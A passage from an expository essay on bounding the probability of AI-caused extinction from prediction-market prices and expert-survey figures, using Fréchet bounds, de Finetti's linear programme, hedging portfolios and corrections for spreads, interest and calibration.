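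Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the four numbers mean. If they are marginal probabilities, each stated without regard to the others, the Fréchet bounds apply. The numbers add up to 3.35, so if they are exact, the joint probability is at least 0.35 (the sum minus 3) and at most 0.75 (the smallest of the four). The product lies inside this interval, but so do 0.40 and 0.70. However, the commenter gave the numbers as maxima, and the true values might be much lower, so he can conclude only that the joint probability is at most 0.75. That does not contradict the people he was arguing with.

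The correlation that the reply referred to would probably raise the answer. A war or a ban on research would make superintelligence by 2035 less likely, so superintelligence is more likely to arrive in futures without such a disruption. If 0.75 and 0.80 are marginal probabilities, the joint probability is between 0.55 and 0.75. It is 0.60 if the two events are independent and higher if they are positively correlated.

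But the numbers may be successive conditional probabilities, where each factor takes the earlier ones as given. The product is then exact, by the chain rule:

$$P(E_1 \text{ and } E_2 \text{ and } E_3 \text{ and } E_4)=P(E_1)\,P(E_2\mid E_1)\,P(E_3\mid E_1,E_2)\,P(E_4\mid E_1,E_2,E_3).$$

Multiplying the factors doesn't assume they are independent, because each conditional probability already accounts for any dependence. If each factor is a maximum, their product is a valid maximum for the overall probability. The commenter's wording partly supports reading his factors as conditional. He gave the probability of superintelligence "while maintaining the current trajectory", which sounds conditional on there being no disruption. He later said forecasters seemed to him to be describing a trajectory that wars, sanctions or restrictions on research could interrupt. On that reading, the first two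 factors multiply to 0.60 whether or not disruptions and superintelligence are correlated. The fourth factor, about what an unaligned superintelligence would do, is plainly conditional too.

The third is less clear, because it is stated as the unconditional probability that the alignment problem remains unsolved by 2035. The chain rule requires the probability that it remains unsolved *given* that superintelligence has arrived without a disruption. That probability could be higher than 0.90 if fast progress leaves less time for safety research, or lower if the same progress produces AI systems that help solve the problem.

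A correct product is the probability that all four things happen. It caps the probability of extinction if extinction requires all four, but it seems doubtful that the second is required. A major disruption might delay superintelligence by two years and still let it arrive by 2035. The probability of extinction along that route has to be added to 0.486, and the total exceeds one half if that probability is more than 0.014. The dates also differ. As the reply pointed out, the post had claimed a probability of at least 0.5 by 2045, and a cap on the risk by 2035 does not contradict that.

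The reply contained a simpler argument. A Manifold market with 34 traders put superintelligence by 2035 at about 40%. If this kind of extinction requires superintelligence, that one price caps its probability by 2035 at 0.40, which is lower than the commenter's product. If 0.40 replaces 0.75 in the commenter's list, the other three numbers don't reduce the upper limit any further. The four numbers now sum to 3.0, so the lower limit is 0 even if every figure is exact.

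The commenter also wrote that he was very unsure of his numbers and would have preferred something closer to 0.5 for each. Four values of 0.5 give a joint probability of about 0.06 if they are factors to be multiplied, but allow anything from 0 to 0.5 if they are marginal probabilities. The choice of reading matters far more here than it did with the higher figures, because the product falls quickly as the numbers get smaller, while the upper limit falls only as fast as the smallest number.

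### Twenty-four risks by 2030

The opposite problem is combining the chances of many possible disasters into the chance of at least one. It arises with *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI experts by the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The survey ran in three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. It covered 24 categories of risk, from loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with people's.

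For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each was by 2030. Under MIT FutureTech's published definitions, harm is catastrophic if it involves more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least 100 billion dollars, or something comparable, such as a global loss of privacy. Assuming AI developers and governments carry on as they are, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm. The probability was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities (such as deception or weapons development), 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for power centralisation, 16.6% for competition between developers or states, and 12.8% for false information. The working paper ranks these five by average severity, and Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?* reports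 that 21.5% is also the highest probability of the 24.

At least one catastrophe would be very likely if the risks were independent. If 18 independent risks each have a probability of 0.10, the probability that none of them produces a catastrophe is 0.9 to the 18th power, or 0.15, so the probability of at least one is 0.85. That figure is too low even for independent risks, because it replaces the higher published numbers with 0.10 and leaves out the other six risks. Under the same assumption, using the five published figures, 0.10 for each of the next thirteen risks, and 0.05 for each of the last six, which the experts rated at 5% or more, gives a probability of at least 0.93.

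The Fréchet bounds put the probability of at least one catastrophe between 0.215 and 1. The upper limit is 1 because the probabilities of the 18 risks alone add up to at least 1.8. The lower limit is the probability of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, the most likely risk, and it applies if the other catastrophes happen only in futures where that one does too. Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote that the 18 figures do not imply a high probability of at least one catastrophe, since the study did not ask about the joint probability and catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated. The press release, carried by GlobeNewswire (2026), also says not to combine the probabilities into one overall figure, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact.

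The categories overlap considerably. An AI system that helped somebody make a biological weapon could belong under dangerous capabilities or under weapons and cyberattacks, as the working paper acknowledges. If every weapons or cyberattack catastrophe is also a dangerous-capabilities catastrophe, the probability of at least one of the two is 0.215. It would be 0.38 if the two were independent, and 0.425 if they could not occur together. Competition between developers is even harder to count as a separate disaster, because its main effect is that somebody releases an unsafe system, which then does harm that falls under another category.

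The experts' disagreements are another reason to distrust the independence figure. Saeri and colleagues found that their panel differed most sharply over how much probability to give to catastrophe. Suppose a fifth of a panel gives each of 18 risks a probability of 0.50 and everyone else gives them 0. The average for each risk is 0.10. Even if the worried fifth regard the risks as independent, and so are nearly certain of at least one catastrophe, the panel's average probability of at least one is only about 0.20. Combining the averages as if they were one person's independent estimates gives 0.85. The real panel was less divided than this, but the same method would still give too high a figure if people who worry about one catastrophe tend to worry about others.

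The warning against any aggregation goes slightly too far. Anyone who accepts 21.5% for dangerous capabilities must accept at least 21.5% for one or more catastrophes, however the categories overlap. Panel members rated only the risks they knew about, so each average comes from between 34 and 163 people. The lower limit avoids this difficulty because it depends on only one average. The 95% confidence interval for that average runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, which measures sampling error and not whether the experts are right. In the press release, Neil Thompson, one of the study's leaders, said that a 10% probability of catastrophe "across so many areas" was deeply worrying. It may be, but the number of areas does not raise the lower limit, which would still be 21.5% if the other 23 risks were removed from the list.

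The survey puts almost no limit on the probability of extinction. If AI kills everyone by 2030, it will have killed more than a million people, so at least one catastrophe will have happened, assuming that the 24 categories cover every way this could come about. "At least one catastrophe" is then a necessary precursor, and extinction can't be more likely than it is. But the upper limit on the precursor's probability is 1. Someone might argue that only three of the categories could end in extinction: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and misalignment, which the experts put at about 17%. The cap would then be the sum of the three probabilities, about 0.60.

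A single probability for a more severe disaster limits the probability of extinction much more tightly. Saeri and colleagues mention earlier forecasting tournaments that set the threshold for catastrophe at about 800 million deaths and produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Someone who accepts even the highest of these has to put the probability of extinction by AI by that date at no more than 0.35%. She can also consistently accept all 24 of the experts' figures, since in their survey a loss of 100 billion dollars counts as a catastrophe even if nobody dies.

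## The general calculation and the portfolio behind it

The formulas so far cover only a single precursor, nested disasters, and all or at least one of the events on a list. A more general procedure works for any finite list of prices and logical relations. For example, it can handle a case those formulas don't cover, in which someone has prices for A, for B, and for B conditional on A, and believes that extinction requires both A and B.

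Boole posed the general problem in 1854. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) quotes his description of the whole theory of probabilities as the task of starting from the probabilities of some events "to find the probability of some other event connected with them". De Finetti solved the problem in six Paris lectures, published in 1937, but only called the result the fundamental theorem of probability in a late textbook.

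According to the theorem, the coherent probabilities of a further event X fill an interval. To find its two end points, we list every possible outcome, meaning every combination of the events happening or not happening, and give outcome $j$ an unknown probability $q_j$. Then we solve

$$\text{maximise, and then minimise,}\quad P(X)=\sum_{j\,:\,X\text{ happens in }j} q_j$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j\,:\,E_i\text{ happens in }j} q_j=p_i\ \text{ for each priced event }E_i,\qquad \sum_j q_j=1,\qquad q_j\ge 0.$$

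Each of these calculations is a linear programme, which finds the largest or smallest value of a sum subject to linear constraints. The interval has no gaps because the constraints are all linear. If two assignments of probabilities match every price, and one makes P(X) 0.10 and the other 0.50, an equal mixture of the two also matches every price and makes P(X) 0.30.

### A published example

*Reassessing Accuracy Rates of Median Decisions* (Capotorti, Lad and Sanfilippo, 2007) introduces the method with two events, $E_1$ with probability 0.7 and $E_2$ with probability 0.2. The problem is to find the probability that either both happen or neither does. The events are logically unrelated, so there are four possible outcomes. If $t$ is the probability that both happen, the probabilities of the other three outcomes follow from the two given probabilities and the fact that all four sum to 1.

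| Outcome | Probability | Same truth value? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither happens | 0.10 + t | Yes |
| Only $E_2$ happens | 0.20 − t | No |
| Only $E_1$ happens | 0.70 − t | No |
| Both happen | t | Yes |

The probability that the two statements have the same truth value is the sum of the first and last rows, $0.10 + 2t$. No entry can be negative, so $t$ is between 0 and 0.20, and this probability is between 0.10 and 0.50. Assuming independence gives $t = 0.14$ and a probability of 0.38.

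Constraints can also come from judgements without a market price. Capotorti and colleagues drop the probability of $E_2$ and suppose instead that "$E_1$ without $E_2$" and "$E_2$ without $E_1$" are equally likely. This adds one linear equation, and the interval becomes 0.40 to 1.

### The two AI precursors

General AI (A, at 0.60), a month-long escape (B, at 0.30) and extinction (X) can each happen or not, which gives eight combinations. If A and B are both necessary for X, the three combinations in which extinction happens without one or both of them are impossible, and the programme excludes them. That A and B are both necessary is a substantive assumption about how AI could kill everyone.

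Five outcomes remain. Given the price of A, the probabilities of the three outcomes that include A must add up to 0.60. Given the price of B, those of the three that include B must add up to 0.30. The table shows one assignment of probabilities that maximizes P(X) and one that minimizes it.

| Outcome | Highest P(X) | Lowest P(X) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A only | 0.30 | 0.60 |
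| B only | 0 | 0.30 |
| A and B, no extinction | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and extinction | 0.30 | 0 |

P(X) cannot exceed 0.30, because extinction is one of the outcomes that make up B, and their probabilities sum to 0.30. The Fréchet bounds gave the same interval, from 0 to 0.30. Several other assignments of probability also produce the lowest value, 0. For example, one could assign 0.30 to "A and B, no extinction" and 0 to "B only".

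### Adding a conditional price

Suppose an exchange also lists a conditional contract, B given A, at 40 cents. If A doesn't happen, the exchange refunds the buyer's 40 cents. If A happens, the contract pays a dollar if B also happens and nothing otherwise. This price is invented, like the other two.

Read as a probability, the price means that P(B | A) = 0.40, so P(A and B) = 0.40 × P(A). This is another linear constraint. Since P(A) is 0.60, the probability that both events happen is 0.24. Every entry in the table is now fixed except the split between the last two rows.

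| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0.34 |
| A only | 0.36 |
| B only | 0.06 |
| A and B, no extinction | 0.24 − x |
| A, B and extinction | x |

The highest possible P(X) falls from 0.30 to 0.24, and the lowest is still 0. The ceiling falls even though the new price implies that an escape is more likely with general AI than without it. Without general AI, the probability of an escape is 0.06 / 0.40, or 0.15. The old ceiling was possible only with the strongest connection that the first two prices allow, in which no escape happens without general AI and P(B | A) is 0.50. Any conditional price below 0.50 rules that out. A conditional price of 0.50 would have left the ceiling at 0.30, and a price of 0.30, at which A and B are independent, would have lowered it to 0.18.

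Someone who distrusts the figure of 0.40 can enter a range instead. If she thinks P(B | A) lies between 0.30 and 0.45, two inequalities replace the equation in the programme, and the ceiling becomes 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27. The programme can also bound conditional probabilities. With the price at 0.40, the probability of extinction given general AI can be anything from 0 to 0.40. The probability of extinction given both A and B can still be anything from 0 to 1, as it could before the third contract existed.

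Capotorti and colleagues' main example, from medicine, shows what it takes to raise a floor. Workers who claim damages for asbestosis, a lung disease, need at least two of three specialists to see it on an X-ray. An earlier analysis by Tweedie and Mengersen had treated the specialists' readings as independent once the patient's true condition was given. If each specialist detected 82% of real cases, the probability that a patient with a positive majority verdict had the disease came to 0.961. Capotorti and colleagues replaced independence with weaker assumptions, chiefly that the specialists are interchangeable and that one positive reading makes another more likely. The same probability could then be anything from 0 to 0.961. (Some of their assumptions compare probabilities under different conditions, which makes the constraints quadratic and the programme harder to solve.)

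They then loosened the figures for the specialists' accuracy to a range of 0.82 to 0.90, which gave an interval from 0 to 0.793. Finally, they added the assumption that a single specialist's positive reading is right at least half the time, which an experienced oncologist told them was a minimal requirement. This narrowed the interval to between 0.772 and 0.793. The lower bound rose so much because the new assumption connected a positive reading to the disease. For AI, the corresponding assumption would be a minimum for the last link, and the prices of A, B and B given A cannot provide one.

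### The cheapest hedge

The ceiling of 0.24 is also the cost, in dollars, of a set of contracts. Suppose someone has promised to pay a dollar if AI causes extinction and wants to be sure she can cover the promise. One contract on B, at 30 cents, would cover it, because B happens whenever X does. If she can also trade the conditional contract, she can cover it for 24 cents.

She buys 0.40 units of A, which cost 24 cents and pay 40 cents if A happens. She also borrows 40 cents, which she must repay in every outcome, and uses it to buy one conditional contract. Ignoring interest, she has spent 24 cents of her own money.

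| Outcome | 0.40 units of A | Conditional contract | Loan | Total | Owed on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0 | 0.40 (refund) | −0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 0.40 (refund) | −0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B, no extinction | 0.40 | 1 | −0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B and extinction | 0.40 | 1 | −0.40 | 1 | 1 |

This is a hedging portfolio, a set of contracts that pays at least as much as a given claim in every possible outcome. This one pays a dollar exactly when A and B both happen. *Infinite Previsions and Finitely Additive Expectations* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2013) uses the same combination of bets to prove that a coherent person's probability that two events both happen must equal the probability of the first times the conditional probability of the second given the first.

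No portfolio that covers X in every outcome can cost less than 24 cents. The previous table with $x$ set at 0.24 is a complete assignment of probabilities that agrees with all three prices, so under it the average payoff of any portfolio equals its cost. That assignment gives X a probability of 0.24, so any portfolio that always covers X has an average payoff, and therefore a cost, of at least 24 cents. Because a 24-cent portfolio does cover X in every outcome, no coherent P(X) can be higher than 0.24. Anyone who has both the portfolio and the assignment can therefore check the ceiling in a few lines, without repeating the search that found it.

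Every linear programme has a partner of this kind, called its dual. Here the first programme finds the assignment with the largest P(X), the dual finds the cheapest hedge, and both give the same number. De Finetti used such portfolios to define the ends of his interval. Maggis (2023), in *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions*, completed the statement by proving that these ends equal the largest and smallest probabilities among all assignments that match the prices. Finance theorists developed the same mathematics in the 1970s to price assets that the market doesn't price directly. Maggis quotes a writer who describes their central theorem as de Finetti's "with discounting thrown in".

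The floor also corresponds to a portfolio, the most valuable one that never pays more than a contract on X. In the example it is the empty portfolio, worth nothing. Contracts on A, on B and on B given A all pay the same whether or not extinction follows A and B, so any portfolio of them pays the same total in the last two rows of the table. A contract on X pays nothing in the fourth row, so that total cannot be above zero. The portfolio cannot pay more than zero in the first three rows either, because X doesn't happen there. Adding another hundred precursor contracts would not raise the floor as long as each combination of precursors that could end in extinction could also end in survival.

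### A bound on beliefs

If an exchange listed X and could somehow pay the winners, the ceiling would limit X's market price. Suppose X traded at 35 cents. A trader could sell one contract on X, buy the hedging portfolio for 24 cents and keep the other 11. If extinction happened, the portfolio would cover the dollar she owed, and if A and B happened without extinction, she would gain another dollar. Traders would repeat this arbitrage, a trade with a certain profit, until prices no longer allowed it.

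Without a contract on X, she has nothing to sell. She can still buy the portfolio, but that is a 24-cent bet that A and B will both happen, and she may lose it. Maggis notes more generally that market prices determine a single price only for positions that traders can reproduce with the contracts on offer. For any other claim, they give only an interval, and no trade forces anyone's probability to fall within it.

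A commentator can therefore announce a 35% chance of extinction while A, B and B given A trade at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.40, and nobody can take money from him for it. He may be coherent, because he may think the market underestimates the probability of an escape or that extinction doesn't require B. The ceiling applies to someone who accepts the three prices as her own probabilities and believes that extinction requires both events. If she also says 35%, she regards 35 cents as a fair price for a contract on X, and a bookmaker could in principle sell it to her and buy the hedging portfolio from her. She would consider each trade fair, but together they would lose her at least 11 cents.

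De Finetti's original argument, as Maggis translates it, concerns a bookmaker who has to accept any bet at his stated odds, in either direction. De Finetti wrote that love or fear of risk may influence the terms when someone makes only a single bet. Nobody takes bets on extinction the way this bookmaker does. Someone who uses the ceiling has to imagine doing so, and someone who refuses to imagine it loses no money.

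The commentator's opinion could also affect the market through trading. If he thinks extinction has a probability of 0.35 and requires an escape, he must give the escape a probability of at least 0.35. A contract on B at 30 cents then looks cheap to him, if he ignores the chance that he won't survive to spend his winnings. If enough people agreed and bought, the price of B would rise, and the ceiling might rise with it. He would be correcting what he sees as a mistake about B, and would have no reason to lower his estimate of extinction.

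### When no assignment fits

The programme is *infeasible* when no assignment of probabilities satisfies all the constraints. It then returns no interval for P(X), not even the uninformative one from 0 to 1, because the inputs contradict one another regardless of X. When all the inputs are prices of unconditional contracts, a theorem that Gilio and Sanfilippo use guarantees that a Dutch book exists whenever the programme is infeasible.

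Conditional prices can cause the same problem. Suppose the contract on B given A traded at 60 cents while A stayed at 0.60 and B at 0.30. These prices imply a probability of 0.36 that A and B both happen, which is more than the 0.30 for B alone. Someone who accepted all three prices would buy the conditional contract and 0.60 units of A, and borrow 60 cents. This combination costs her 36 cents and, after she repays the loan, leaves her with a dollar if A and B both happen and nothing otherwise. She would also sell a contract on B for 30 cents. She would then lose $1.06 if B happened without A and six cents otherwise.

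The prices can also contradict an assumption. Finger gives the example of a doctor who thinks that a disease appears only in people with at least two of three particular genes. Studies find each gene in 60% of patients. If the doctor were right, patients would have at least two of the genes on average, but the three frequencies add up to an average of only 1.8. The data and the hypothesis are each consistent, but together they make the programme infeasible.

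The same thing happens in the AI example if someone assumes that only a general system could stay out of its developer's control for a month. This removes the outcome "B only", which has a probability of 0.06 under the three prices. B can then happen only together with A, so its probability would have to be 0.24, but it trades at 0.30. They have to give up either the assumption or one of the prices, and the calculation doesn't determine which. If they instead treat the assumption as nearly true and allow "B only" a probability of up to 0.02, the programme is still infeasible, and it remains so until that limit is raised to 0.06.

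An infeasible programme gives no interval, which is different from giving a very narrow one. If a mistaken price of B given A brought the ceiling for extinction close to zero, a reader might find this reassuring. If the price then moved slightly further and contradicted the others, there would be no ceiling until someone corrected it.

### How many outcomes

The difficulty in larger problems is the list of outcomes, which doubles with every event. Ten logically independent events have 1,024 outcomes, twenty have about a million and thirty have more than a billion. The 24 risks in Saeri and colleagues' survey, with extinction as a twenty-fifth event, would produce about 34 million. Conditional contracts can make the list grow faster still. Each can win, lose or be called off, so Gilio and Sanfilippo count $3^n$ outcomes for $n$ logically independent conditional events. (The contract on B given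 A added no outcomes above, because A and B were already on the list.)

Computer scientists call the problem of deciding whether any assignment fits a list of probabilities *probabilistic satisfiability*, and it is NP-complete. This means that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most experts doubt that such a method exists. Finger reports that the problem can be this hard even when it is easy to decide whether the statements, without their probabilities, can all be true together. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025) repeats the classification for a formal logic for reasoning about such probabilities.

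A solution can be quick to check because it doesn't need many outcomes. If any assignment fits $k$ prices, there is one that gives a positive probability to at most $k+1$ outcomes. The first calculation for A and B had two prices, and the assignment with the highest P(X) used three of the five outcomes. With thirty prices, a solution needs at most 31 of the billion or so outcomes, but we still have to find them.

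Finger describes a method called column generation that searches for the relevant outcomes without listing every possible one. When used to find a ceiling for P(X), the method can be described in terms of portfolios. The computer starts with a short list of outcomes that can match the prices, and finds the cheapest portfolio that covers X in all of them. It then looks for an outcome off the list in which the portfolio would pay too little. It adds any such outcome to the list and solves the programme again, repeating until there are none. The portfolio then covers X in every possible outcome, and its cost is the true ceiling. Each search is a hard logical problem in the worst case, but existing software solves many such problems quickly.

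Some large problems are easy because few pairs of events are directly linked. *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2025) shows that the programme then needs only on the order of $n \cdot d^w$ unknowns, where $n$ is the number of variables, $d$ is the number of values each can take, and $w$ is the size of the largest group that must be considered together. Suppose forty yes-or-no events form a chain, and each price or assumption links only neighbouring events. Then $d$ and $w$ are both 2, and the formula gives 160, compared with about a trillion outcomes in the full list.

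Logical relations can shorten the list further. Because they are nested, the contracts on 1,000 deaths, a million deaths and a tenth of humanity, together with extinction, have only five possible outcomes, rather than the 16 they would have if they were logically independent. Twenty such thresholds would have 21 outcomes instead of about a million, few enough to do the calculation in a spreadsheet.

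## From a quoted price to a probability

The calculations so far use 0.60 for A and 0.30 for B as exact probabilities, but a quote on an exchange usually supports only a range of probabilities. The bounds on the probability of extinction have to allow for that whole range.

### Two prices for one contract

On an exchange, Yes and No together normally cost more than a dollar. In November 2026, in Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, Yes cost 21 cents and No cost 85 cents for a valuation between \$1.75 trillion and \$2 trillion. Buying Yes made sense for someone who put the probability above 21%, and buying No made sense for someone who put it below 15%. Anyone in between had no reason to trade. The site displayed the midpoint, 18%, in one place and 21% in another.

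The eight Yes prices added up to \$1.14, although exactly one of the outcomes could happen, so they are incoherent if read as probabilities. But nobody could profit from this, because selling all eight contracts would have brought in only 88 cents, and the seller would certainly have had to pay out a dollar. If each outcome instead gets a range of probabilities, from its selling price to its buying price, it is possible to pick one probability from each range so that they add up to 1.

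The ceiling on the probability of extinction comes from the buying price, because anyone assembling the hedging portfolio has to pay what sellers ask. If a necessary precursor had the quotes above, P(X) would be at most 0.21, not 0.18.

Fees widen the range further. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes a Kalshi contract on whether US prices would rise by more than 0.3% in April 2025. Yes cost 32 cents and No cost 72 cents, which gives a range of 0.28 to 0.32. The fee for accepting an offer added about a cent and a half to either price, widening the range to about 0.27 to 0.34. Only \$16.80 worth of No was available at 72 cents, so even a small order could have moved the lower end of the range.

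### Money tied up for years

At 4% interest, 35 cents in a bank would grow to about 50 cents in nine years. If an exchange pays no interest, a trader should therefore pay 35 cents for a Yes contract that settles in nine years only if she thinks the probability of Yes is above 0.50. The price could stay at 0.35 even if every trader believed the probability was 0.49, so a ceiling of 0.35 based on that price would be too low.

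The price could also be too high, because buyers of No tie up money as well. No costs 65 cents, which would grow to about 93 cents in the bank, so buying it makes sense only for someone who puts the probability of Yes below about 0.07. In general, if a dollar in the bank grows to $g$ dollars by settlement, a price $\pi$ is compatible with any probability from

$$1-g(1-\pi)\quad\text{to}\quad g\pi,$$

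with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off. For a price of 0.35, nine years and 4% interest, the range is 0.07 to 0.50.

Low-priced contracts are more likely to be overpriced than underpriced. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, summarises the economist Werner Antweiler's explanation. If a contract trades at 20 cents, someone who thinks it is worth 22 cents stakes 20 cents on Yes and expects to gain 10%. Someone who thinks it is worth 18 cents has to stake 80 cents on No, for an expected gain of 2.5%. The second trader is more likely to keep the money in the bank instead, so the price drifts up towards 50 cents. Even if every trader knew that an event was impossible, Yes could trade at almost 30 cents with nine years to wait, because buying No would not earn more than the bank pays until No cost less than about 70 cents.

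*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) gives a real example. For months in 2025, No traded at around 96 cents on Polymarket's question about whether Jesus Christ would return that year. Traders were probably asking for a return of about 4% on money they could not use until the market settled, since few can have thought the event had a 4% chance of happening.

Gebele and Matthes model a price as the probability multiplied by a discount factor for the delay. Using contracts that stayed at 90 cents or more, they estimated the discount rate at roughly 3% to 7% a year. Long-dated contracts in this group tended to look more underpriced than short-dated ones, and correcting for the discount removed 48% to 88% of that tendency. But the formula cannot be right for both Yes and No, because over nine years at 4% it would value the two together at 70 cents, and creating the pair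 costs a dollar. Dividing the price of a cheap contract by the discount factor therefore gives a safe upper limit on its probability, but probably a poor estimate.

Interest on traders' positions reduces the problem. Kalshi pays a variable rate on cash and open positions, listed on its help page as 3.50% a year. If a trader could get 4% elsewhere, the range for the 35-cent contract narrows to about 0.32 to 0.37. This range is approximate because, as Maresca notes, exchanges pay interest on a position's current value rather than its purchase price. Polymarket introduced a 4% reward in September 2025, but blocmates' *Polymarket Introduces 4% Annualized Yield for Long-Term Market Positions* (2025) reported that it covered only selected markets, such as those on the 2028 presidential election. Anyone using a long-dated AI contract would need to check whether it qualifies.

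The distortion may be smaller in practice than in theory. Maresca had language models trade with one another in simulated markets where he knew the true probability. Lengthening the wait from four days to two years distorted prices by only 0.72 percentage points, whereas an earlier study of the exchange Intrade found distortions of 4.7 to 10.9 points. Paying interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy. But language models may trade more rationally than people do, and two years is much shorter than nine.

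### What the average trader believes

Even without spreads or delays, a price can differ from traders' average belief. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, worked out how large the difference can be. He assumed that traders care only about expected profit, that no single trader can move the price, and that each has a fixed budget unrelated to their beliefs. Such a trader spends the whole budget on Yes if she thinks the probability is above the price, and on No if she thinks it is below.

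Suppose Yes trades at 30 cents. Each pair of contracts then takes 30 cents from a Yes buyer and 70 cents from a No buyer, so 30% of the money belongs to people who put the probability above 0.30. The price reveals nothing else about their beliefs. The average is lowest if the Yes buyers are all barely above 0.30 and the No buyers all say 0, which gives 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. It is highest if the Yes buyers are all certain and the No buyers are all barely below 0.30, which gives 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.51. In general, the mean belief lies strictly between

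$$\pi^2\quad\text{and}\quad 2\pi-\pi^2.$$

For A, at 0.60, that means anything from 0.36 to 0.84.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied that these assumptions were a "worst-case scenario". Real traders dislike risk, so they usually bet more when they disagree more with the price, and the strength of their opinions then affects the price. Wolfers and Zitzewitz tested several attitudes to risk against data, including logarithmic utility, under which the price equals the mean belief. On the eve of the 2004 US election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls found that 62% of people thought he was more likely to win. Wolfers and Zitzewitz looked for patterns of belief that fit both numbers. The mean belief was between 0.54 and 0.59 under every combination of assumptions they tried.

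The reply is convincing for a contract like that one, where the price is near 50 cents and most people's beliefs are not far apart. It is weaker for contracts on AI disasters, which tend to have low prices and extreme disagreement, the two conditions under which the gap between price and mean belief is widest. As Manski observed, his range is narrow for extreme prices, at least in percentage points. At one cent it runs from 0.0001 to 0.0199, but the upper end is almost double the price, which matters if that contract's price is used as a ceiling on the probability of extinction.

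Manski also advised caution in applying his result, since real traders may not behave as he assumed. His range is best used to check how much a conclusion depends on the price being an average.

### Prices that contradict one another

Some sets of prices are inconsistent by more than a spread can explain. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) searched for such sets among Polymarket questions that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025. They averaged the prices of completed trades over very short periods, left out times when an outcome already looked nearly certain, and counted only gaps of at least five cents on the dollar.

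In 7,051 of about 17,200 yes/no contracts, Yes and No together at some point cost less than their guaranteed payout. In 662 of the 1,578 markets with several outcomes, the combined price of all the Yes contracts was above or below their guaranteed payout. Saguillo and colleagues estimate that traders made about \$40 million from such mismatches.

The counts are probably too high, because the study used prices from completed trades rather than quotes that someone could have accepted at the same moment. It also set a contract's price to zero if the contract had not traded for two and a half hours, which would make a pair look like a bargain if only one side had traded recently. All the mismatches it found between Yes and No were in that direction. The profit estimate uses traders' actual purchases, but it groups trades that one account made within about an hour, so it may include people who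 bought Yes, saw the price move and then bought No.

Contradictions between separate questions matter more for the bounds, because A and B would be separate questions. Saguillo and colleagues had a language model check 46,360 pairs of markets on the 2024 US election for related questions, then reviewed 374 candidates by hand. In 13 pairs, an answer in one market settled an answer in the other. Prices in these pairs mostly conflicted when little money was available to trade, and the maximum profit averaged around \$100. The four pairs with reported figures earned traders about \$95,000 in total, a tiny part of the \$40 million. Arbitrage evidently does much less to keep separate questions consistent, so we can't assume it has already done so for a set of AI contracts.

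### How often prices have been right

If traders' beliefs are hard to recover from prices, one can instead measure how often events happened at each price. A market is calibrated if events priced at 30 cents happen 30% of the time. Most recent studies find that prices are informative but somewhat biased.

Bürgi and colleagues studied over 300,000 Kalshi prices from the last ten days before markets closed. Events with higher prices happened more often, but people who bought contracts for less than ten cents lost over 60% of their money. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analyzed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that prices are too close to 50 cents when settlement is more than a month away. The bias was most persistent in political contracts, where a price of 70 cents a week before settlement corresponded to a probability of about 83%.

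If AI contracts behaved like Kalshi's political contracts more than a month from settlement, Le's estimate would raise A from 0.60 to about 0.67 and lower B from 0.30 to about 0.19. This uses only his correction for prices being too close to 50 cents and ignores any general tilt towards Yes or No. The ceiling from B would then be too high, which is safer than a ceiling that is too low.

But there is little reason to expect AI contracts to behave the same way. Le sorted Kalshi's contracts into sports, politics, cryptocurrency, finance, weather and entertainment, and his model predicted poorly when he tested it on a category he had left out. His Kalshi data run from July 2021 to December 2025, so no contract in them could have lasted five years. Other recent work has concentrated on questions that settle quickly. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) found that the calibration of sports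 contracts changes as settlement approaches, and *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) deals with daily temperatures.

Good calibration across thousands of contracts can hide errors on the difficult ones. Joshua Clinton, a political scientist who led a study of nearly 2,500 markets on the 2024 US election, told Reuters that most races are not competitive, so overall scores don't necessarily show how markets perform in close contests (*Prediction markets face US midterms test as election bets soar*, The Straits Times, 2026). A contract on whether an AI system will escape by 2035 has no large group of similar, settled contracts to compare it with.

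### The example with ranges

Suppose that, after considering all this, someone puts the probability of A between 0.50 and 0.70 and the probability of B between 0.22 and 0.38. Each price equation in the linear programme then becomes two inequalities, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

| | With exact prices | With ranges |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both happen | 0 to 0.30 | 0 to 0.38 |
| A and B both happen, if independent | 0.18 | 0.11 to 0.27 |
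| At least one happens | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.50 to 1 |
| P(X), if extinction requires both | 0 to 0.30 | 0 to 0.38 |
| P(X), if it requires both, and B given A is 0.40 | 0 to 0.24 | 0 to 0.28 |
| P(X), if it requires at least one | 0 to 0.90 | 0 to 1 |

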